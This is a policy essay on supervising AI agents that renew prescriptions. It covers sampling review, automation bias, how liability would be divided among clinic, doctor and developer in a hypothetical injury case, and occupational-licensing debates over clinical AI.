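Supervisors of human workers get to know the person they supervise. Under the five rights of delegation, a nurse must judge whether this aide can do this task, and a nurse who has worked with Rosa for a year can. Ms Ortiz reads a new paralegal's drafts line by line at first and later skims them. An agent's good record on one kind of case is weaker evidence than a person's of how it will do on another kind, and the agent can change overnight. Halfway through the Boston study, Brodeur and colleagues replaced the model behind AMIE with a smaller one because the first had become slow. They expected little loss in quality, and the results show no obvious sign of any. But a supervisor who had learned the first model's habits would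 have been watching for the wrong things.

People also ask for help. When Mrs Hill coughs over her soup, Tom calls the nurse, so the nurse doesn't need to watch every spoonful. Software can be designed to do this too. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in India, which sends questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on the reply. This works only if the software detects when it can't answer. Mrs Duarte's agent did not treat the swelling as a problem, so nothing triggered a question.

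Finally, people hesitate when they are unsure. An aide slows down or looks at the nurse before she starts, and a teacher can hear an assistant stumble over fractions. AI-written text usually reads just as smoothly when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible but untested that this fluency makes automation bias worse. Human hesitation is easy to overrate as a signal, though. In the AMIE trial, the doctors were more confident in their diagnoses and plans than the nurse practitioners and physician assistants were, but their diagnoses and plans were no better.

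### What software gives a supervisor instead

Unlike Rosa's morning, an agent's work leaves a full record that people can review. In the UK classroom trial, the platform stored every draft, what the tutor did with it and what the pupil finally saw.

Sampling is more useful when there is a record of every conversation. Suppose Dr Hale's sample turns up one renewal in which the patient had mentioned swollen lips. She, or a program, can search every past conversation for lips, tongue and throat, and the clinics can phone the other patients that afternoon. Finding one mistake by an agent can therefore lead to every other case of the same mistake, if somebody thinks to look, whereas finding an aide's mistake leads to a conversation with the aide.

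Copies of the same version of an AI agent behave alike across sites when they have the same instructions and tools, though their answers to similar patients can vary between runs. Fifty clinics can therefore pool their samples of the agent's work, and a fault that a nurse notices at one clinic is a reason to check the others. Patients and records still differ between sites, so finding no errors in a sample from a city hospital doesn't show that the agent is safe to use in a rural clinic where half the lab results are missing.

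A second system can check all 2,000 decisions at little cost. AMIE's designers used one to screen each reply for medical advice. A second system can also help the human reviewer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors in which, as in Pakistan, three of the six AI recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy score and, for each case, a traffic-light rating averaged from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The plausible range is wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points, but this is one of the few measures that have worked in a trial.

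Software checks can also approve wrong answers, because models trained on much the same texts may miss the same errors. Using models from different families, as that trial did, reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Testing can also become part of routine supervision. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe how their company monitors an agent that turns spoken consultations into entries in patients' charts. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 scoring guides for 823 cases, and the company tests changes to the system in controlled experiments before releasing them. A supervisor who knows about this testing has some protection against an update that suddenly changes how the agent works.

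### When a signature is supervision

Bar-Ilan University's *AI in Healthcare Needs More Than a Human in the Loop* asks whether the physician is supervising or "merely lending institutional legitimacy to an automated process." The evidence deployers usually offer cannot settle this. *KnowBench* (2026), which reports on one company's own note-writing system, found that clinicians left at least 95.7% of the drafted text unchanged across more than a million signed notes. The notes may have been excellent, or the clinicians may have skimmed them. The system also learns from each correction, so if doctors regularly let a certain kind of error through, their corrections won't teach the system to avoid it.

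A better test is to measure what the reviewer catches. Each week, a deployer could add 20 fake renewals that should be rejected to Dr Hale's queue, with safeguards to keep them from reaching a pharmacy. Reviewing them would take her about 40 minutes. Airport security services do much the same when they add fake images of weapons to X-ray scans. If she catches 18, her approval is a meaningful check, but if she catches six, the clinic knows that the agent has in effect been working unsupervised under a doctor's name.

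Whoever signs off also needs enough time for each case, information besides the agent's own summary, and freedom to say no. The UK tutors had all three and changed a quarter of the drafts, so their supervision was real, though labor-intensive. AMIE's overseers had them too, and their sign-off gave some protection against invented details and weak follow-up plans but very little against a wrong diagnosis. A doctor with 14 seconds per renewal has none of them, and neither does a clinician who is only the named prescriber under Utah's waiver. In those cases, requiring a signature shifts the blame to someone who could not have prevented the harm.

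The threat of punishment does not fix this by itself, as the lawyers who went on filing invented citations showed.

An occupational approach would require a named supervisor and limit her workload. Some American states already cap how many nurse practitioners or physician assistants one doctor may supervise. For an agent, the cap should count decisions, because one agent can do the work of hundreds of people. A doctor who spent two minutes on each renewal and did nothing else could approve 240 in eight hours, and a sensible cap would be lower. A product approach would focus on tools such as logs, flags, a stop button and a screen that shows the reviewer the evidence before the agent's conclusion. The EU's AI Act requires much of this from providers but sets no limit on the reviewer's workload, and the experiments suggest that good tools don't make up for giving a reviewer too much to read.

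Dr Hale can cover 2,000 renewals if she combines the methods. Say 60 involve blood thinners or other drugs for which a mistake can quickly do serious harm. She approves those before they go out, which takes two hours. She also decides the 40 cases flagged by a second system and checks a random 100 of the rest afterwards. In total, she reviews 200 cases in six hours and 40 minutes. If the labels on the other 1,800 bottles also carried her name, those patients would reasonably believe that a doctor had looked at their renewal.

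## Who answers for harm, and how an AI agent is corrected or withdrawn

Suppose one of those 1,800 bottles is Mrs Duarte's. She told the agent in passing that her lips had swelled one Sunday, but it renewed her lisinopril for three months. The second system didn't flag her case, and Dr Hale's random sample didn't include it. Five weeks later Mrs Duarte's tongue and throat swell until she can't breathe. A paramedic gets a tube into her windpipe just in time. She is 71 and retired, and her voice never fully recovers.

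The clinic deployed the agent, which a separate company had developed. Mrs Duarte could sue the clinic, the developer or Dr Hale, and she would have to prove something different against each. The details vary by state, but the general rules are much the same across the United States.

### Suing the clinic and the doctor

If a doctor had renewed the drug after hearing about the swelling, Mrs Duarte would have an ordinary malpractice claim. She would have to show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, that a reasonably competent doctor would have acted differently, that the mistake caused her injury and that she suffered a loss. Another doctor could testify that any competent doctor would have stopped the lisinopril.

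Causation would be the hardest part to prove, and it would be just as hard in a claim about software. This kind of swelling can come back after a patient stops the drug, mostly within the first month, so the defence could argue that she would have had the attack anyway. The five-week gap helps her because it is longer than a month. The transcript also helps, because it records what was said, whereas a doctor might remember the conversation differently.

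Patients rarely sue an aide personally. Under *vicarious liability*, an employer is responsible for wrongs that workers commit in the course of their work, even if the employer wasn't careless. When an aide drops a resident, the nursing home pays if the resident proves that the aide was an employee, was doing her job at the time and was careless. The home profits from the aide's work and controls it, and it usually has more money than she does.

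Those reasons apply equally to a clinic that uses an AI agent, but vicarious liability doesn't fit, because it requires somebody to have committed a wrong and software, which isn't a legal person, can't legally commit one. A business is still unlikely to escape liability by blaming its software. In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that its website chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay, but for its own failure to take reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. A clinic that had chosen and tested its agent carefully might win on that point.

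A legislature could solve the problem by making a deployer liable for an agent's conduct whenever it would be liable for an employee's. Mrs Duarte would then need to prove only that a competent clinician would have stopped the drug. The law would also have to rule out any argument by the clinic that the developer runs the agent as an outside contractor, since businesses usually aren't responsible for contractors' mistakes.

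The claim against Dr Hale would be for negligent delegation or negligent supervision. The supervision claim is weak. She read 100 of the 1,900 renewals that she had neither approved in advance nor received as flagged cases, so she had about a 5% chance of seeing this one. Mrs Duarte has to show that better conduct would *probably* have prevented the injury, and reading those 100 more carefully would not meet that test. Perversely, thin supervision therefore makes the supervisor harder to sue.

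Mrs Duarte's lawyer would have a better case against the decision to delegate. The lawyer could argue that a reasonable doctor would not have let lisinopril renewals go out unread unless every mention of swelling reached a person. The same argument works against the clinic, much as it would if the clinic had given the job to an untrained aide.

Malpractice insurance would pay an award against the clinic or Dr Hale up to the policy's limit, unless the policy excludes decisions made by software. Insurers also have some influence over safety, because they can raise the premium or refuse cover if a clinic lets too much of the agent's work go out unread. But they have little claims history for AI agents, so early premiums will be partly guesswork.

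Mrs Duarte could also complain to the medical board. The board can't award her money, but it can discipline Dr Hale for delegating unsafely, even without proof that anyone was hurt.

### Suing the developer

Under product law, Mrs Duarte would first have to persuade the court that the agent is a product, a question American courts have not settled. She could then argue that its design was defective, but she would need to show a reasonable alternative. A simple one is available, since the developer could have programmed the agent to stop and call a doctor whenever a patient on this type of drug mentions swelling of the lips, tongue or face. Her expert would have to run the conversation through the altered system and show that it catches "my lips were a bit puffy on Sunday".

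If the developer's specification required the agent to hand over such cases, the claimant could argue that the agent departed from its intended design. Courts call this a manufacturing defect, and the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness or offer a better design. The argument is largely untested for software, because lawyers developed it for things like a cracked bottle, which differs from the rest of its batch. A language model that answers the same question differently on different days is somewhat similar, since one answer can differ from the rest.

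A claim for failure to warn may be no easier. Mrs Duarte must show that the developer gave no adequate warning and that one would have changed what somebody did. A notice on her screen saying "AI can make mistakes" would not have told her that swollen lips matter. For prescription drugs and devices, most states let the manufacturer meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor. If the developer had told Dr Hale that the agent misses one in four side effects that patients mention casually, it would have a good defence, and Mrs Duarte would have a much stronger claim against Dr Hale.

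The developer is the obvious defendant. The plaintiff could also sue the company behind the underlying language model if that model was defective, though the company would probably reply that a general model isn't built to manage blood pressure. Courts usually treat hospitals and clinics as users rather than sellers of medical products, so the clinic would rarely face strict liability.

| Claim | Against | What she must prove, apart from her injury and its medical cause | Main obstacle |
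|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | Clinic | A worker's carelessness in the course of the job | The agent isn't legally a worker |
| Negligent delegation or supervision | Dr Hale, clinic | A reasonable doctor or clinic would have delegated less or checked more, and this would have prevented the injury | Checking a sample would probably have missed her |
| Design defect | Developer | A reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury | The court must accept that the agent is a product, and the developer holds most of the evidence |
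| Failure to warn | Developer | A better warning would have changed what somebody did | The developer may have warned the doctor |

Contracts can weaken even a strong claim. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't held liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A company selling a renewal agent could use the same clause. It should count for less in Mrs Duarte's case, because no doctor made a final decision about her, but she would have to persuade a court of that.

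In practice she would sue everyone, and each defendant would blame the others.

### Following authority and control

In an issue brief of 29 October 2026, the AMA proposed dividing responsibility for harm from clinical AI. According to Nonalgorithmic, the division depends on each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent or reduce harm. Developers would answer for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the clinical judgement they can meaningfully exercise. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's reasoning that doctors shouldn't be expected to protect patients from harm by clinical AI when so much of its development and deployment is beyond their control.

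In Mrs Duarte's case the developer would carry a large share of the responsibility, since only it could test the agent on hundreds of patients with swollen lips and change how it responds. The clinic would answer for letting these renewals go out unread. Dr Hale never saw the case, so she could not exercise judgement about this patient. Her share would depend on whether she helped design the sampling scheme, including which drugs' renewals could go unread, or only worked within it.

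*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also targets indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract promises to cover another's legal costs. If a clinic has agreed to indemnify the developer, the clinic will pay even when a court finds the developer liable. Any law that divides liability according to each party's control needs to limit these clauses, or the party with the better lawyers will use them to shift its liability to the other.

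Bettelheim reports that in November the AMA went further and asked for federal and state laws to protect physicians when AI products injure patients even though the physicians used them as intended. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and publish their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the organisation would answer for the product's harmful errors.

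The AMA has a good argument that an AI system might make a plausible recommendation from incomplete lab results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may have no way to check what went in. But a liability shield that covers doctors only when they use a product "as intended" leaves a gap. A developer can instruct doctors to review every output, and a doctor with 14 seconds per renewal would then never be using the product as intended, so the shield would fail the doctors who need it most. A broad shield would remove one of the few reasons a busy doctor has to read carefully. Lawyers who can lose their licences still filed invented citations, and it is hard to believe that they would have checked more if nobody could punish them.

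Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, makes the same complaint but wants AI kept out of medical practice unless a physician is clearly accountable. In a letter to Utah's AI office, Public Citizen (2026) wrote that no algorithm can meet a licensed professional's obligations, and that clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. The AMA, by contrast, would protect the physician and make the companies pay. If a legislature protected physicians before it had settled the developer's liability, a patient in Mrs Duarte's position could have nobody to sue.

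### Following the level of autonomy

Bressman and colleagues tie liability to the licence they propose for AI systems. According to Penn LDI's summary, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable when the system has a restricted licence or performs a higher-risk function. Liability would shift to the developer as the system gains autonomy, for example over lower-risk functions.

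This is more predictable than the AMA's test, because everyone would know before the first renewal who would pay, and insurers could set prices accordingly. A developer would also have a reason not to ask for more autonomy than its system can handle. The difficulty is in intermediate cases, where a doctor supervises on paper but reads one case in 19. A developer could keep selling its agent under a restricted licence to clinics that have no time to supervise it, which would leave the liability with the clinics. The AMA's test deals with this better, because it depends on what Dr Hale could actually have prevented.

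Under the Cicero Institute's model bill, a licensed company has a provider–patient relationship with any patient who is treated by its AI service and reasonably relies on it. The company therefore owes the patient a professional duty, must meet a standard of care and can be held civilly liable. This would improve on current law for Mrs Duarte, who could compare the renewal with what a reasonable human provider would have done, without having to argue about whether software is a product or find an alternative design. The company would also have to carry malpractice insurance and a surety bond of at least $50,000. The institute points out that users of unregulated health apps have no such protection.

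During the provisional period, however, the bill caps *non-economic* damages (pain, disability and loss of enjoyment of life) for companies that substantially comply with the act. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence, recklessness or wilful misconduct, and it doesn't limit damages for economic losses such as medical bills. Each state would set the amount. If the cap were $250,000 and a jury found that Mrs Duarte lost $40,000 in medical costs and suffered $600,000 in non-economic harm, she would receive $290,000 instead of $640,000. A software engineer with the same injury could also claim years of lost salary in full, so the cap most affects people who are retired or poorly paid.

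Patients of a fully autonomous service would have to acknowledge a notice about the liability cap before treatment. The notice is honest, but patients whose only alternative is a long wait may not feel free to refuse. The cap also applies during the period when the state knows least about the system. Cicero argues that companies won't enter the market without some certainty about their losses. That may be true, but a public compensation fund could give them the same certainty without leaving patients undercompensated.

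The bill also protects individuals. The company's medical director is not automatically professionally liable for the AI's outputs, and no other licensing board may discipline someone for lawfully relying on a licensed service. A medical board could still investigate Dr Hale for independent misconduct, but merely trusting the agent might not count as misconduct. According to Nonalgorithmic, version 2.1 keeps the cap and both protections.

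### Federal bills and Utah

Two federal proposals treat AI systems as products. According to Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*, the AI LEAD Act would allow lawsuits over design defects, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty (a specific promise about the product). If the developer had advertised that its agent catches dangerous side effects, Mrs Duarte could rely on that promise. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would add a duty on developers to prevent foreseeable harm. It would treat deployers who "substantially modify" a system or intentionally misuse it as developers. If a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, each would be liable for the full damages, so Mrs Duarte could collect everything from whichever company had money. The clinic wrote its own instructions for the agent and may count as a developer under the draft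 for that reason.

Utah has left liability for harm to existing law, since its waiver for Doctronic binds only the state. A Utah patient harmed by a renewal, which costs $4 according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, can still sue for malpractice, negligence or a defective product, but would face all the obstacles in the table above. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, so an injured patient would at least have a policy to claim on.

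Utah also has a general AI law that clarifies the liability of businesses that use AI and the defences open to them, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. A company accused of breaking the state's consumer protection laws can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the offending statement. The Air Canada tribunal reached the same rule on its own, but Utah's rule covers consumer protection cases, not malpractice.

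### Duties that a product does not owe

In a 2017 paper, summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Doctors or Devices?*, the law professor Jane Bambauer examined how well four of a doctor's professional duties would fit medical AI: competence, confidentiality, warning third parties who are in danger, and avoiding conflicts of interest. She pointed out that medical AI mostly provides knowledge, as doctors do, whereas a conventional device takes a measurement or delivers a treatment. She offered no concrete scheme but suggested that regulators think of such systems more as they think of professionals.

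Bambauer expected competence to be the easy duty, because tests of it reward memory and consistent reasoning, which are trivially easy for computers. That now looks too optimistic about conversations. Mrs Duarte's agent could probably have answered an exam question about whether lisinopril can cause swelling, but it failed to connect that fact with a passing remark. Bambauer was more convincing on the other three duties, where product law has least to offer.

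A breach of confidentiality may not involve a product defect. An app that sells Mrs Duarte's medical history to an advertiser may be working exactly as its maker designed it. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, covers providers, insurers and firms that handle data for them, but usually not a company whose chatbot she uses directly. Bambauer also saw a conflict between secrecy and usefulness, since much of the value of medical AI comes from pooling many patients' records to find new patterns. Cicero's bill would treat a licensed company as a health care provider under state privacy law and bind it to HIPAA whenever HIPAA's own conditions apply.

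The duty to warn, by contrast, protects people other than the patient. California doctors must report patients whose disorders cause lapses of consciousness, because they could endanger others on the road. Mrs Duarte might mention to an AI agent that she has blacked out twice while driving, and an agent that talks to half a million people a year would hear such things far more often than any doctor. Bambauer feared that companies would choose not to look for these dangers because customers want privacy. Under a professional duty, a regulator could ask why a company had switched off that kind of detection, whereas under product law the company could reply that nobody had claimed the product would do it.

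Loyalty matters most when the company behind the agent also sells something else. Bambauer worried that a company would use its relationship with patients to promote its own devices, although she accepted that it should be free to recommend them when they are the right choice. Cicero's bill calls for the AI service to act solely in the patient's best clinical interest, a phrase that could come from a code of medical ethics, but its detailed rules are looser. A company can satisfy the duty by clearly disclosing its financial link to the pharmacy it recommends, even if a human doctor might reasonably have chosen another one. The bill's advertising ban is stronger, and easier to enforce because it is a design requirement that an inspector can check on a screen.

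Legislators could therefore write most of these duties into product rules one at a time. But those rules would cover only conflicts someone had foreseen, while a general duty of loyalty also covers tricks that companies invent later.

### Probation, suspension and a public register

None of these lawsuits would stop the agent from renewing the next patient's lisinopril. Under Bressman and colleagues' scheme, the digital board would correct or withdraw the agent. The board's public database would work roughly like the National Practitioner Data Bank, to which hospitals and medical boards now report disciplined doctors, and would also list each model's corrective action plan.

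Probation adapts well to AI agents. A doctor on probation may keep working if a colleague reviews her charts. For Mrs Duarte's agent, probation could mean that a doctor again approves every renewal for this class of drug before it goes out, while statin renewals continue as before. The board could end probation after the agent had correctly stopped renewals for 300 invented patients in a row who mention swelling in different ways, which would suggest a miss rate below about 1%.

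Suspending an agent is harder because it serves so many patients. When a board suspends one doctor, her patients find another. If it suspends an agent that decides 2,000 renewals a day for fifty clinics, doctors must spend about 67 hours a day on those renewals or patients will run out of medicine. A regulator that knows this will hesitate, so a large system's licence may be harder to take away than a person's. The best safeguard is to plan for suspension. Cicero's bill makes every company file a plan for insolvency, loss of its licence or leaving the market, and hand all patient data to a named successor within 72 hours. It doesn't provide anyone to do the renewals, though. A clinic could prepare by keeping the previous version of the agent ready to run and by arranging for pharmacists to give short emergency supplies.

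A register of AI agents has to define what each entry identifies, a question that never comes up for aides. If a state finds that an aide abused a resident, the entry applies to her at every nursing home in the country because she is the same person wherever she works. But developers update software every few weeks and can sell it under a new name. A clinic can learn little about version 4.5 from a finding against version 4.2, because the updates may have removed the fault or introduced a worse one.

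Regulators should record faults and misconduct separately. A fault, such as failing to notice swollen lips, should be recorded against the version and every product built on it until the developer shows an independent tester that the fault is gone. Misconduct, such as hiding reports of injuries or releasing an update untested, should be recorded permanently against the company and its responsible officers, even if they rename the product or start another firm. There is little reason to keep a permanent finding against a version that nobody uses any more.

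Updates can also destroy evidence. The version that renewed Mrs Duarte's drug will have been replaced long before her case reaches a court. Cicero's bill would help by requiring a snapshot of each version to be kept, but only for two years. Patients in many states have about that long just to file a malpractice suit, and they sometimes don't discover the cause of an injury at once. If a company closes, the bill requires its liability insurance to continue for a year beyond the deadline for suing, so the insurance could outlast the evidence needed to claim on it. Extending the snapshot rule to match would cost little more than storage.

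### Punishing something that cannot be punished

Rosa is careful partly because she could lose her job and her place on the registry. An AI agent has no such motive, so the threat of suspension doesn't make it more careful. Developers can train it to make fewer mistakes of a given kind, which changes its behaviour more reliably than a reprimand changes most people's, but deterrence has to work on the people who decide what to release. Fines on the developer help somewhat, though a manager who expects to leave before a fine arrives may not care much. Cicero's bill requires a responsible official, who would at least sign the filings by name.

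The agent also owns nothing, so a judgment against it would be worthless. Most aides couldn't pay a large judgment either, and the law has long made their employers pay instead. But an AI agent's company may also be unable to pay. Character.AI, the chatbot company that Pennsylvania sued over its false psychiatrist, was in bankruptcy within months. Insurance and a bond protect patients against this if the amounts are large enough. Cicero's bill gives $1 million per incident and $3 million in total as an example of suitable cover. Those figures are ordinary for one doctor, who sees perhaps a few thousand patients a year, but an AI agent could see many more. The bill does tell applicants to take account of the number of patients, and regulators would have to insist that they do.

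They would have to, because the same fault appears in every clinic at once. Suppose the agent handles 500,000 renewals a year, a tenth of them are for lisinopril and similar drugs, and one in 500 of those patients, or 100 people, mentions swelling. If the agent overlooks a quarter of the mentions, it wrongly renews the drug for 25 people a year. Most will avoid a severe attack, but if four have attacks as bad as Mrs Duarte's and each wins $1 million, a $3 million policy runs out before the fourth is paid.

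If 25 patients a year are spread over fifty clinics, each clinic sees one every two years. No clinic would see a pattern, and each might blame its case on bad luck. A hospital that treats the attack may not even know that an AI system renewed the drug. Reports therefore have to go to one place that can add them up. Cicero's bill has useful definitions for this. Its reportable events include material near misses, and its adverse events include failing to pass a patient to a human in time. A patient whose lips swell and recover would count only if somebody recognised the danger, so the company should also have to search its own transcripts.

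Once somebody finds the fault, scale becomes an advantage. The developer of Mrs Duarte's agent can add the rule about swelling and send it to all fifty clinics the same afternoon. The rule will stay in every copy, whereas some aides retrained on a lift will go back to the old way.

A correction can do damage just as quickly. If the new rule reacts to the word "swelling", it will also stop renewals for patients whose ankles swell, a common and usually harmless effect of another blood pressure drug, amlodipine. Dr Hale could have thousands of cases to review and easily miss the two or three that matter. A careful developer would rerun all its old tests and try the change in a few clinics for a week before releasing it everywhere. At 25 wrong renewals a year, the delay would let through an average of one more every two weeks. In the meantime, the clinics could have a doctor read every lisinopril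 renewal, about 200 a day.

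## Who should set the limits, and whom they protect

A rule that a doctor must read every lisinopril renewal would probably have protected Mrs Duarte. It would also give doctors about 200 more renewals a day to charge for. Nobody can tell from the wording of such a rule whether its writers meant to protect patients or their own income. Members of a profession usually write its rules or sit on the boards that do, and they gain when the rules keep other people out. Critics of the occupational approach expect the professions to keep AI agents out in the same way.

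### What licensing does to supply, price and quality

A licence protects clients who can't judge quality for themselves by keeping out people who fail the test. It also leaves fewer people to do the work, so they can charge more. Economists have measured both effects, mostly by comparing states that license an occupation with states that don't.

In *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?* (2019), Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared places on either side of state borders and estimated that licensing reduces the number of people in an occupation by 17–27%. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas found that licensing raises wages by 15% and cuts employment by 29%. Even after allowing for improvements in quality, they estimated a net loss of 12% of the total benefit that workers and consumers get from an occupation.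 Workers bore most of the loss because their higher pay did not make up for the cost of qualifying.

A 2015 White House report, *Occupational Licensing: A Framework for Policymakers*, found that stricter licensing went with higher prices in 9 of the 11 studies it reviewed on prices, but with better quality in only 2 of the 12 on quality. Kleiner and Robert Kudrle (2000) compared the teeth of new Air Force recruits and found that those from states with tougher dental licensing did not have healthier teeth, although dentists there charged more.

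The best counterexample comes from American midwives between 1900 and 1940, when states and cities introduced licences at different times. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), Mark Anderson and colleagues found that licensing cut mothers' deaths by about 7%. Many midwives of that period had little formal training, so even a basic test could keep out dangerous ones, whereas modern dentists have already spent years at dental school before they sit the licensing exam.

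AI agents are in some ways closer to the midwives. Outside device law, hardly anyone has to test an agent before it starts advising people, so a first compulsory test might do more good than the average licence. But a rule that a professional must read each decision would take up the professional's time in every case, so its effects on price and supply would be much more like those of ordinary licensing.

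### What happened when nurse practitioners gained independence

More than half the states let nurse practitioners diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. The others require some form of agreement with a doctor, who often charges a fee for it. The American Medical Association has campaigned for years to keep those requirements, arguing that doctors' longer training protects patients.

Mary Mundinger and colleagues (2000) randomly assigned 1,316 patients in New York to nurse practitioners or doctors who had the same authority in primary care, and found no difference in patients' health after six months. Mundinger was dean of a nursing school, so she had a professional interest too, but others have reached similar results. A 2018 Cochrane review, *Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care*, pooled 18 randomised trials and concluded that patients of nurses probably do as well or better.

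Studies of changes in state law have found similar results. Kleiner and colleagues (2016), in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, found that tighter limits on nurse practitioners raised the price of a child's check-up by 3–16%, but found no sign of an effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums. Diane Alexander and Molly Schnell (2019) found that when states let nurse practitioners prescribe independently, people reported better mental health and suicides fell. Most of the gain was in places with few doctors.

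The evidence from emergency care is less reassuring. David Chan and Yiqun Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, studied Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments where chance largely determined whether a patient saw a nurse practitioner or a doctor. Patients of nurse practitioners stayed 11% longer and had 20% more preventable hospital admissions over the next 30 days. But a randomly chosen nurse practitioner performed better than a randomly chosen doctor 38% of the time.

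The doctors' associations were therefore mostly wrong about primary care but had a point about emergencies. A single rule for all settings made primary care more expensive with no measurable gain in safety. The same could easily happen with AI agents, and a regulator could avoid it by asking for evidence for each task. The overlap also means that a professional title is only a rough guide to performance. An agent's performance is easier to measure directly, since testers can give it the same thousand cases as its competitors.

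### The dentists of North Carolina

In the early 2000s, people without dental licences in North Carolina began whitening teeth in salons and shopping centres for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the state's Board of Dental Examiners, mostly about the low prices and seldom about injuries. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. The board sent at least 47 letters telling people to stop, many with a warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime, and these providers left the market.

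The Federal Trade Commission accused North Carolina's dental board of shutting out rivals. The board replied that antitrust law does not apply to state agencies. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against the board, six to three. If active members of an occupation control the board that regulates it, the board is immune from antitrust law only when the state actively supervises it. An official with no stake in the market must review the substance of the board's decisions and be able to veto or change them. Justice Alito dissented, arguing that the board was a state agency because the state had created it, and that courts would struggle to decide when professionals "control" a board.

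Companies soon used the ruling. The telemedicine firm Teladoc sued the Texas Medical Board over a rule that would have stopped its doctors from prescribing to patients they hadn't met in person. A federal judge blocked the rule in 2015, and the state legislature changed the law two years later. LegalZoom, which sells legal forms online, sued the North Carolina State Bar in 2015 and settled that year. The settlement let it keep selling forms there if a local lawyer reviewed its templates.

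An AI company could bring the same kind of antitrust suit if a medical board run by doctors ordered it to stop renewing prescriptions and no disinterested official had reviewed the order. Utah's board could only ask the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot, so the decision stayed with officials who do not compete with the company. That protected the state legally, but the people who knew most about prescribing had no vote on whether to suspend the pilot.

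The ruling also leaves the professions other ways to get the rules they want. Antitrust law does not stop them from lobbying legislators, and it does not apply to rules that a state's supreme court adopts itself, as Arkansas's did when it extended lawyers' supervision duties to AI.

### What each group wants for AI

Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that the AMA's policy that AI should work under a doctor's direction came partly from the Texas Medical Association. The Texas association opposes AI as an independent tool for diagnosis or prescribing, and it asked its delegates to take the issue to the AMA. Philip Bernard, who chairs the Texas association's AI committee, argues that letting autonomous agents replace a doctor's decisions would break down the doctor-patient relationship.

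The details of the AMA's policy are harder to defend on safety grounds alone. It requires a "qualified human" at set points in clinical decisions and defines that person as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI (reprinted in Tyroch's proposed AMA resolution, *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, 2026). This definition excludes nurse practitioners, even in states where they may prescribe on their own authority. Tyroch also wanted a model law to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) from enabling independent licences for AI.

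Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* sets the AMA's view against a JAMA opinion piece by Ezekiel Emanuel and others, who argue that generative AI rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks, from gathering information to managing chronic disease, and that keeping humans in the loop may make outcomes worse. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. That is a fair question about emergencies, but it doesn't apply to Mrs Duarte's usual renewal. The experiments on automation bias also weaken the AMA's case, because a doctor's presence protects patients only if the doctor catches the AI's errors.

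Nurses' unions oppose any licensing of AI. AFT's *Healthcare workers warn* reports that nurses and doctors in the AFT, a teachers' union that also represents health workers, fear hospitals would use licensed AI as a reason not to hire staff, especially in rural areas. Michael Massey, a doctor in training, expects that fewer doctors would choose primary care if AI took over its visits. The unions have jobs at stake, but their concern about staffing is also a concern for patients, because studies have linked fewer nurses to more deaths.

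The AFT also fears that hospitals could use the Cicero bill's "anti-protectionism" language to attack staffing minimums. The August version gives hospitals little basis for this. Its purpose clause contrasts public health with "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions", but its voting rule covers only restrictions on AI providers.

The California Nurses Association, a union, sponsored a bill that would require hospitals and clinics to take reasonable steps so that professionals who use AI advice can still exercise independent judgement. The bill would protect clinicians from their employers as much as it would protect patients from software. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists and social workers, supported the bill, according to its *Bill Analysis* (2026).

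The Cicero Institute argues that people without access to a doctor are already being harmed. It also has investors in mind, and its memo (2026) promises to protect entrepreneurs from "turf wars" and capture by existing professions. The history of nurse practitioners suggests that these dangers are real.

### Six votes to tighten a rule

The bill's remedy is to require a two-thirds vote of an advisory board for rules that would create a material new barrier to entering the market. Suppose a state has adopted the bill and, after Mrs Duarte's injury, the director of the licensing agency wants every company that renews this type of drug to pass a test with 300 invented patients who mention swelling. Benchmarks count as rules for this purpose, so if the test would create such a barrier, the director would first need six of the board's nine votes.

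The governor appoints all nine members and can remove any of them without giving a reason. Four are licensed health professionals, one represents the public, and four are experts in fields such as AI, health technology or patient safety. If all four health professionals and the public member backed the test, they would still need one more vote. The section on membership doesn't bar the four experts from working for AI companies.

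The director must also publish findings that substantial evidence supports the test and that no less restrictive measure would work. A company could argue that an on-screen warning would be enough, and the state would have to show otherwise. Dropping the test later would not require a vote. The director can still restrict a single company without asking the board, which offers some protection, but a fault common to several companies would be slow to fix.

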